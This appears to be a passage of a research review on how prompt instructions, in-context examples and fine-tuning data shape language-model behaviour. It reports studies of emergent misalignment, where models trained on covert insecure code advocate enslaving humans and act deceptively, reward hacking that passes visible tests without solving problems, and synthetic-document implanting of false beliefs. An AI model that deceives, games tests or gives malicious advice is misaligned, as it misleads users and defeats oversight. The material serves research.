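The closest recent counterpart to the misleading templates is a test by Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They told Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to a sum. The prompts contained no examples. Their main measure is how often a model gives the ordinary correct answer despite the instruction, counting only questions that it gets right under a normal instruction:

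$$P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ are the model's answers under the normal and the unusual instruction.

On a reading-comprehension dataset, this failure rate was 96% for the smallest model, 98% at 2 billion parameters, 81% at 4 billion, 25% at 9 billion and 4% at 27 billion. A model that picked at random among the four options would also fail 25% of the time, but the 4% can't be chance. The smallest models behaved like T0++, doing the familiar task whatever the instruction asked for, while the largest clearly used the instruction's meaning.

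The results for models of intermediate size depended heavily on the instruction's wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three versions of the same instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have obeyed some versions almost always and others hardly ever. Larger models did not always do better, and on one set of arithmetic problems the failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' reasoning and, for tasks with fixed options, read the answer from the first token, which makes it hard to follow an instruction that requires finding the right answer and then avoiding it.

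Reasoning does seem to help. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a set of 1,012 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against the habits models pick up in fine-tuning. On the English half, Qwen3-235B scored 54% with reasoning and 40% without. On requests for deliberately incorrect answers, it scored 58% with reasoning and 22% without. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 76%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34% overall and zero on deliberately incorrect answers.

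So the claim that models do a familiar task regardless of what the instruction means no longer holds for large models, though it still holds for small ones. The finding about irrelevant instructions may well still hold, because it never depended on models being bad at reading instructions and people show the same pattern, but none of these newer tests repeats it. Correct examples don't always make up for a weakness in following instructions. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that 20 instruction-tuned models often failed at simple directives when the format of the option labels changed, and that adding three examples to the prompt brought no statistically significant improvement.

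### When the examples contradict the instruction

A model may understand an instruction and still disobey it when another instruction contradicts it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), eight models obeyed a single constraint at least 94% of the time. But when the user's message contradicted the constraint in the system prompt, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

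*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested an instruction against a single example that contradicted it. The instruction told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another. For instance, the researchers told the model to read "mouse" as "letter" and then had it complete a sentence about mailing an envelope. Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. Adding one sentence that used the words the opposite way round, with a "letter" eating crumbs, reversed the preference. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, so the example worked only because the model had taken in the instruction it contradicted, at least in this model.

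Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran the larger experiment, on 13 models. A user's instruction opened the conversation, for example to translate every question into Russian. Between 1 and 50 replies followed that the researchers had written in the assistant's place, all of them doing something else, such as translating into French. The model then had to answer a new question. Some of the instructions asked for the same fixed phrase every time and others for full replies. These are the average shares of answers that followed the instruction, for five of the models:

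| Model | Fixed phrase | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 32% |

In the fixed-phrase tests, nine of the 13 models followed the instruction at most half the time after three or fewer contradicting replies. Qwen3-235B, the model that adapted to a wrong operator sign, stopped following the instruction almost immediately. Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after 50 contradicting replies, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the instruction as just one more piece of evidence. Its training may have given instructions a special status. Whether instructions or examples in a prompt have more influence therefore depends on the model.

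Obedience also changes within a model. In the tests with full replies, reasoning raised it from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4. Models were less likely to imitate varied replies than a repeated phrase. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller traced this to the variety of the output, not to whether the task required engaging with the question. A conversation full of varied French replies is closer to real use than one that repeats a slogan, so the fixed-phrase figures probably exaggerate how easily examples override instructions in practice.

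The content of the instruction mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6. In the fixed-phrase tests, it followed instructions to write something true or in line with its training, such as that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful, 87% of the time. When the instruction asked for the false or unwelcome phrase and the example replies gave the acceptable one, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. Camassa and Shiller describe this as stronger adherence to instructions that agree with the model's values. A simpler reading is that Claude usually wrote the acceptable phrase whether it came from the instruction or the examples, and that what it had learned in training outweighed both.

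## Training experiments with altered instructions or wrong answers

Instruction-tuning data introduces each task with a written definition and often an example or two. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered this data much as the earlier experiments altered prompts. They removed the meaning from the definitions and gave the examples wrong answers, and the trained models performed almost as well as models trained on the original data. This experiment tested narrower claims than the two it seems to confirm, that descriptions have no effect in training and that wrong answers teach only the format.

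### Empty definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each training item contained a task definition, one or two examples with answers, and a new input for the model to answer. A "simplified" definition listed only the permitted labels, or was blank if the task had free-text answers. For a task of choosing which of two middle sentences makes a short story implausible, the simplified definition gives only the labels 1 and 2. "Delusive" examples had wrong answers in the right form. If the task is to complete "soda is to can as water is to", the answer in such an example is a single word other than "bottle".

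Models trained with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models trained with the originals. With the larger LLaMA-7B, simplifying the definitions lowered classification accuracy only from 59.2% to 56.6%. Delusive examples did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, but correct examples gave slightly better results from 200 items per task.

With so little training, most of the improvement came from learning the format. Training on a single item per task raised the share of classification answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and raised accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so a model at this level can't be getting much from the meaning of a definition, and removing that meaning lowers its accuracy little. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%. The models had then learned something about the tasks themselves,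 and correct examples had begun to help.

The models trained with simplified definitions also received them in the test, so the comparison shows that a model can do without the meaning of a definition, but not that it ignores the meaning when it is there. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions at test time for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on text from an OpenAI model, it lost 9.6 points on free-text tasks but only 3.4 on classification.

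No model in this experiment was trained to produce a wrong answer. The wrong answers appeared only in the examples in the prompt, and the target answer for each new input was always correct. The design is therefore closer to Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant templates than to a training set full of wrong demonstrations.

Kung and Peng found that delusive examples in the test prompts lowered scores, even for the model trained with them. Scores fell most on word analogies, where an example shows which relation to complete, rather than on the kind of classification task that Min and colleagues had used.

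### Wrong answers as training targets

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model to write wrong answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 reasoning traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. These traces are long written solutions in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes backtracks. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.3% on four mathematics tests when all the traces ended in the right answer, and 63.1% when they all ended in a wrong answer. Before fine-tuning, the model's four scores averaged 54.2% (the paper's table misprints this as 56.7%), so the wrong-answer traces produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that the right-answer traces did.

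The exact size of the 3.2-point gap is not very reliable, because most of it comes from one 30-problem competition in which one model solved 12 problems and the other solved 9.

Li and colleagues also replaced digits in correct traces with random ones. The average score was still 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced, but fell to 2.7% with all of them replaced. Kossen and colleagues saw similarly flat accuracy with partly randomized labels, and the explanation is similar. A random digit is right one time in ten, so after 70% replacement the right digit still appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would still rank the right digit first. When every digit is random, the model can no longer learn any arithmetic from the traces. The result at 70% is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the digits, and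 the drop at 100% suggests that it learned from them.

According to the paper's subtitle, structure matters and content doesn't. Li and colleagues base this on experiments in which they altered all the reasoning steps. Shuffling the steps gave an average of 56.1%, deleting them gave 49.5%, and inserting out-of-place steps gave 44.5%. These changes hurt performance more than wrong final answers did, but much less than fully random digits. A trace whose steps don't follow from one another also arguably has bad content.

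*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training trace on smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: correct solutions written by people, traces from Gemma-2-27B that ended in the right answer, and traces from Gemma-2-27B that ended in the wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after training on right-answer traces and 40% after training on wrong-answer traces. Training on wrong-answer traces also gave better results than training on human solutions on the harder MATH problems and on programming.

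The comparison with human solutions doesn't separate the effect of correctness from that of style. The human solutions started with a training loss of 0.86, compared with about 0.58 for the model-written traces, so their wording was less familiar to the model. Training on human solutions paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B, instead of the originals, raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH from 30% to 37%, which was higher than with either kind of model-written trace.

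Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer traces from the same model gives a cleaner test, and how much wrong answers lowered scores varied a lot. The drop was zero on GSM8K and 4 points on MATH for Gemma-2-2B. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, models scored 34% to 38% after training on right-answer traces and 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces. Before training, all three models scored zero on this puzzle when their prompts contained no examples.

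A wrong final answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning was wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. They then had the model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 18% on MATH after training on a mixture containing 25% of these solutions, about the same as after training on human solutions. When trained only on the wrong solutions, it scored 8%, compared with 12% before this training.

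In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) found a far larger effect from wrong final answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces for reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on questions about age, religion and nationality that invite stereotyped answers. The last row of this table averages the three topics for questions whose answer is stated in the text.

| Study | Model and test | No training | Right final answers | Wrong final answers |
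|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, four mathematics tests | 54% | 66% | 63% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Kabra and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, reading questions | 71% | 91% | 16% |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning introduces harmful biases, but the model's scores look more like a general failure to answer questions than added prejudice. It scored between 11% and 16% on every topic, whether or not the text contained the answer. Training on all the traces, both right and wrong, still led to better scores on these questions than no training, with an average of 78%.

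### Random labels without an existing ability

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained image classifiers from scratch, with no relevant ability to start from, after replacing the true labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily by memorizing them, since nothing in an image predicted its label. On new images they did no better than chance.

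Unlike many of the language models that Min and colleagues tested, the image classifiers could not already do the task. They had to learn the link between images and labels from the training data, and random labels removed that link.

The networks can still learn a good deal from the images, even when their answers are useless. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) added data augmentation, the usual practice of training on altered copies of each image. All layers except the last ones then learned useful features, and only those last layers fitted the random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also treats memorizing networks as able to capture real structure in their inputs.

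### The same code, requested for a different reason

Changing a request while keeping the reply fixed can also change what a model learns. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user. The model then advocated enslaving humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. The paper calls this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow set of bad examples to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

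Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One kept the users' requests and replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment in their tests. The second control matters more here because the model was trained to write exactly the same code as in the original dataset, and only the text before the code differed.

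Their explanation is that the request gives the assistant a benign reason to write the vulnerable code. An assistant that silently adds a vulnerability nobody asked for looks malicious, while one that supplies it for a lesson is doing what the user asked.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the protection was less complete than it had seemed. They confirmed that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When they added a remark that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same remark, so the remark alone wasn't the cause. GPT-4o trained on the educational dataset reached only 0.3%.

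The GPT-4.1 result fits poorly with the explanation from motives. If the educational purpose had made the insecure code innocent, mentioning such a purpose should have been especially safe. Instead, the model seems to have linked some of the bad behaviour to contexts that resemble its training data.

A model can also link misaligned behavior to a context without any instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a bored user's question was about a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

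### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses this effect of wording as a training method. A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait adds an instruction that asks for the trait, then removes the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training item began by saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model later replied in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish but not the capitals.

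Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. The arithmetic of the loss shows why this could matter. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, each token has a raw score $z$. If the token in the training data has probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

Suppose a Spanish word has probability 0.01 after an English question. The training step pushes its score up with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the strength falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. Training then teaches the model little about Spanish, but it still pushes the model towards capitals, because the instruction doesn't make them more likely.

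This works only if the instruction describes the trait. In the insecure-code data, a system prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment, as did a more specific one saying that its code often contains subtle errors. An irrelevant string did not, and neither did a placebo that closely resembled the specific prompt but didn't mention errors. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. Then a prompt that only named the assistant Bob worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a persona called Alice, who writes in capitals.

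Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four other settings. One was reward hacking, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on such code. With two of their four inoculation instructions, it solved more problems correctly than before the training. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much worse. A single example of a reward hack, used in place of an instruction, was among the best inoculation prompts.

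Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between this and the instruction's later effectiveness ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could calculate it. These results support the account based on surprise, with some exceptions. None of the instructions produced any reward hacking in the base model before training, yet they worked. The model may have learned to follow such instructions during training. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "respond" as if a user's solution was correct worked far worse than telling it to "behave" that way.

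These results agree with the finding that models learn equally well with irrelevant instructions, though they seem to contradict it at first. An irrelevant sentence doesn't help to predict the answers, so training teaches the answers as usual. Webson and Pavlick counted this as a success because they wanted the model to learn what was in the answers, but Tan and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted to prevent part of that learning. A relevant instruction can matter greatly in training, but its full effect shows only when the model is tested without it.

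Like the educational requests, inoculation often leaves a model that still shows the trait when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation on data that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question has a particular format. When given that format without a system prompt, the inoculated models almost never identified as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the inoculated models identified as Hitler almost every time. They also did so at a substantial rate when given an instruction with the opposite meaning. The instruction's meaning evidently matters during training, but the trained model can respond to similar wording even when the meaning is reversed.

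The training instruction triggered less misalignment when the model had written the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When the test prompt included that instruction, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that before training, inoculation prompts often failed to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests.

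### Does an existing ability make content unimportant?

The content of training data may matter little when training brings out an ability the model already has, but a lot when training teaches a new link between inputs and answers or implies a motive. This would explain many of these results.

The mathematics results give some support to the first part of the explanation. Before any training on traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 84.8% on the easiest of the four tests, and training it to reason at length may have helped it use what it knew. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that ordinary models have such unused ability. A small Qwen model solved a further 23% to 33% of the problems when given the opening steps of a reasoning model's solutions. Some of these successes may be luck, since the model got a fresh attempt with each longer hint and often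 failed again when the hint grew. Countdown is the opposite case, and it also fits the explanation. The models could not do the puzzle without examples, and right answers roughly doubled their scores after training. The image classifiers with random labels are the extreme case, because they had no existing ability to bring out and the labels contained nothing to learn.

A model that already has an ability may not need correct demonstrations to perform well, but bad ones can still damage it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the reading questions correctly before Kabra and colleagues trained it on wrong-answer traces, and only 16% afterwards. Training with fully random digits lowered Qwen's score from 84.8% to 5.4% on the test it had been best at.

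How much of the training text is wrong seems to matter at least as much. A mathematics trace can run to thousands of tokens, and if only a calculation near the end is wrong, nearly all of it still teaches good reasoning. The traces in Kabra and colleagues' experiment were much shorter, averaging about 140 tokens when the trained model answered correctly and 240 when it didn't. A misreading of the passage could take up much of a trace that short. This would explain why training on wrong final answers reduced performance slightly in one study and caused a collapse in another. None of these experiments varied the model's ability and the amount of wrong text separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

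An existing ability may help bad behaviour spread. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on six artificial tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version of the answer. They then taught it the misaligned version of one task in one domain (the experiment's equivalent of a subject area). The better the model had originally learned the task, the more the misaligned version spread to other domains, which is the opposite of what a developer would hope for. However, the experiment used only six tasks, and its "misaligned" answers were arbitrary alternatives, not really harmful ones.

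The part about motives fits the contrast between secretly and openly insecure code. It may also explain why false trivia answers had effects far beyond trivia, since confident, obvious falsehoods look deliberate, unlike a slip in a long calculation. But the mathematics studies measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether wrong-answer traces also changed how the models behaved elsewhere.

One of Tan and colleagues' datasets is harder to explain. It contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The system prompt about malice also suppressed this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd answers as signs of malicious intent, but an explanation broad enough to cover harmless tastes in music risks fitting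 any result.

Surprise is easier to measure than motive because training loss measures it directly, but a low loss doesn't mean the data are harmless. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions that were wrong throughout and, separately, on traces with right answers. The starting losses were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.57, but the model's score on MATH fell to 8% with the wrong solutions and rose to 23% with the right-answer traces. Fluent mathematical prose is easy to predict even when its lemmas are false, and averaging the loss over all tokens can obscure a high loss on the few from which the model learns the mistake.

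## The same statements given in a prompt and in training documents

The most direct way to test whether prompts predict the effects of training is to give a model the same text in a prompt and in training documents, then ask the same questions in both cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using invented facts that a model could not already know from pretraining.

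### Invented facts in the prompt or in the weights

The experiments used four main datasets. The simplest contains a hundred nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tests whether the model can reverse them by asking whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The second tests syllogisms. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The third, from earlier work on reversals, describes fictional celebrities. The largest takes 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaces the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words, and spreads the facts over 2,200 short articles.

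Lampinen and colleagues used a data-matched design, in which the model got its facts from the same set of documents in both conditions. In one condition, they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents and then asked the questions without the documents in the prompt. In the other, they put the documents in the prompt, followed by the question. For the largest datasets, they included only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt because the model performed badly with very long prompts. An answer counted as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the wrong options.

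On the celebrity reversals, the model scored close to 100% with the documents in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. On the syllogisms, it scored above chance after fine-tuning, but much higher with the documents in the prompt. The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain the near-zero score, because each question had four possible names and a model that had learned nothing would have scored about 25%. The training data also described a second group of celebrities in both orders, so their names did appear after descriptions. The fine-tuned model always preferred those names. Fine-tuning therefore failed to teach the reversed facts and also taught the model a preference that led to wrong answers.

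### One reversal from start to finish

One sentence in the celebrity dataset, which also appears in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Write $a$ for the name and $b$ for the description. Leaving out the word "is", fine-tuning on this sentence lowers

$$-\log p_\theta(a) - \log p_\theta(b \mid a).$$

The second term trains the model to continue the name with the description. The test question gives the description of the film's director and requires the name, so a correct answer depends on a high value of $p_{\theta'}(a \mid b)$, which does not appear in this loss. The two sentences express the same fact, but they are different strings, and making one likely does not force the other to become likely.

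If the sentence $s$ is in the prompt instead, the model computes $p_\theta(a \mid s, b)$. It can attend from the film's title in the question to the same title in $s$, where the director's name is nearby.

To fix the fine-tuned model, Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to write more training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and also gave it the whole dataset and asked it what each document implied in light of the others. One such inference is that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Training on that sentence adds $-\log p_\theta(a \mid b)$ to the loss, which is the term needed to pass the test. The model fine-tuned on the enlarged dataset scored about as high as the prompted one, and often higher on the dataset of 110 categories.

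Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*, which followed up something two of them had noticed during the Pangolin experiments. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, models given the description were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observed the failure even in models trained on trillions of tokens, and attributed this to the many facts that are rare in any body of text. To remedy it, they trained on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

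A model can fail to reverse a relation from its training data even when it has learned how to reverse relations. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training small transformers from scratch on 20,000 relations and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models could recall the relations in the direction they had seen, and could reverse a relation stated in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. For example, a model that had seen "Plato taught Aristotle" only in that order could complete "Plato taught", and could name Aristotle's teacher if the prompt included the original sentence, but would almost always fail to name him without it.

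| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | After training on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

When the experimenters put the relevant training document in the context, along with some irrelevant ones, the models answered the missing reversals well. This worked only because some of the training documents had contained a relation together with its reversal. Without such documents, the models scored around 12%. The ability to use information in a prompt flexibly is therefore learned in training, and a model can lack it.

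Even for pretrained models, the advantage of prompts has limits. A smaller Gemini model with 8 billion parameters did worse on syllogisms with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words greatly reduced the prompted score on reversals, so the near-perfect result depends partly on familiar-looking names. When the documents gave only the larger category something belonged to, and the model had to infer its other properties, the prompt helped very little.

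A fine-tuned model can also get reversals right when other facts support the same answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings may guess that eagles are birds, even if its training data only stated that birds include eagles. Real training data contains many such overlapping facts, so fine-tuning probably handles reversals better on ordinary text about familiar things than the celebrity experiment suggests.

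### Acting on a description

For security, whether a fact changes a model's behaviour matters more than whether the model can state it. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model would act on descriptions of Pangolin and six other fictitious chatbots. One chatbot answered every question incorrectly, and another replied to the name of a country with its international calling code. The model had to reply as the chatbot named in the prompt would, without first writing out any reasoning.

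GPT-3 did this correctly 2% of the time before finetuning. Finetuning on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot raised the figure to at most 6%, an increase the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. Using 300 paraphrases instead of copies raised it to 17%. Demonstrations of three other chatbots at work did not help unless the data also contained paraphrases.

Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrases help. One possible reason is that a model can learn a repeated sentence as a fixed string, whereas 300 wordings have little in common except their meaning. Another is that the paraphrases vary the word order. To act as Pangolin, a model must get from the name to German, and the reversal failure suggests that a wording that puts German first gives no practice in that direction.

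The models had much less trouble remembering the descriptions than acting on them. Given enough data, even the smallest could answer newly worded questions about what a chatbot did. Larger models were better at acting on what they had learned, but they were also better at these tasks when the description was in the prompt, so only part of the improvement comes from better learning from training data. The small transformers in *Latent learning* showed a similar gap. They could recite a code's definition, but they could not encode a message using entries they had never practised unless the definition was in the prompt.

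Performance fell further when the model had to combine two documents. If one said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answered in German, a prompt that mentioned only Latent's assistant should have led to a German reply. The best model was right 9% of the time on average across all seven chatbots, though GPT-3 did answer in German most of the time with one version of the prompt. Later work suggests that models can do better than 9% at this kind of inference. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models have since learned hidden concepts from training items that each held only part of the necessary information.

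As in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, the descriptions also made a difference to later training. Berglund and colleagues trained one LLaMA-7B model with the descriptions of Pangolin and another without them. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded replies more likely, on prompts that named Pangolin and asked in English for a film review. The reward for a reply $y$ was

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y),$$

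where the first term runs from 0 to 1 and $\text{German}(y)$ is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. The model without the descriptions learned to write glowing English reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. It never discovered that German paid ten times as much. The other model was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a reply that the model sometimes produces. The descriptions presumably made German replies just likely enough for the reward to reinforce them. After this training, the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

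### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers now often implant facts with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Social Priors* (2026) lists three common kinds of claim: facts about the world, facts about the model's own training, and statements about how AI systems behave.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared document training, prompting and mechanistic editing, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. For document training, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which the claim was true and had a language model turn it into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, about 20 million tokens in all. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they used the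 best one. Mechanistic editing changes the weights to replace one association with another, without ordinary training.

The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). To see how widely models applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked them for smart oven code, safety rules for bakery kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both did well on such indirect tests, while editing mostly failed.

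The documents in this experiment already spelled out many of the claim's implications, as the model-written inferences did in the earlier one, which may be why they did not show the disadvantage that Lampinen and colleagues found. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different kinds there were, variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tests. A corpus of paraphrases was much less effective on the indirect tests.

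Prompting and document training differed most clearly when the claim was challenged. In one test, an instruction told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on documents.

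Models treated obvious falsehoods as true less consistently. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

When a prompted model abandons a claim, it may only be obeying the newer instruction. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but abandoned the claim under scrutiny, so this kind of test does distinguish pretending from whatever document training produces.

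Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from a prompt or from training documents. The exceptions were the most obvious falsehoods.

A harder test used a probe to search for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have responded to the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

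This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts because it compares a system prompt with 20 million tokens of documents. The difference may come partly from the amount of text rather than its location. Adding 20 exchanges to the prompt, eight of them supporting the false claim, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The result is good evidence that large-scale document training can implant durable beliefs, but it doesn't show how much effect a single document would have in a prompt or in training.

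### Whether the model can see where a claim came from

A model can see that a claim in its prompt comes from the prompt. Training data may also name the sources of its claims, but the model can no longer see this information when it answers a question.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the named sources matter by rewriting their documents in three versions, one naming only real, reputable people and institutions, one naming only fictional ones, and one naming none. The models believed the claims about equally in each case. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered more. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but that rewriting changed much more than the apparent authority of the text.

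Berglund and colleagues found that models can learn which source is more reliable. In the training data, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the data also contained a description without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. When these unsourced descriptions agreed with the first outlet for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model repeated that outlet's description for 92% of the remaining 20. When they agreed with each outlet equally often, it did so for 60%.

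The two results are compatible. Berglund and colleagues' data included sources that disagreed and showed which was usually right, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so judging their sources would not have helped the model. A source's record of being right can have more effect than a respectable name alone, which seems to have little. However, the chatbot experiment tested only whether the model repeated the more reliable source's description. Early attempts to test whether it would act on that description were inconclusive.

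Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured the effect of a visible source. They put a false statement in the system prompt, between markers labelling it a fact, then asked questions that depended on it. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the statement without mentioning, in the answer or the reasoning before it, that it came from the prompt, so a response that begins by citing the provided facts counts as a failure.

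By this measure, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of only 0.09 on simple questions. The model still went along with some false statements, but it nearly always named the prompt as the source. In a smaller experiment, it acted on the statement in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

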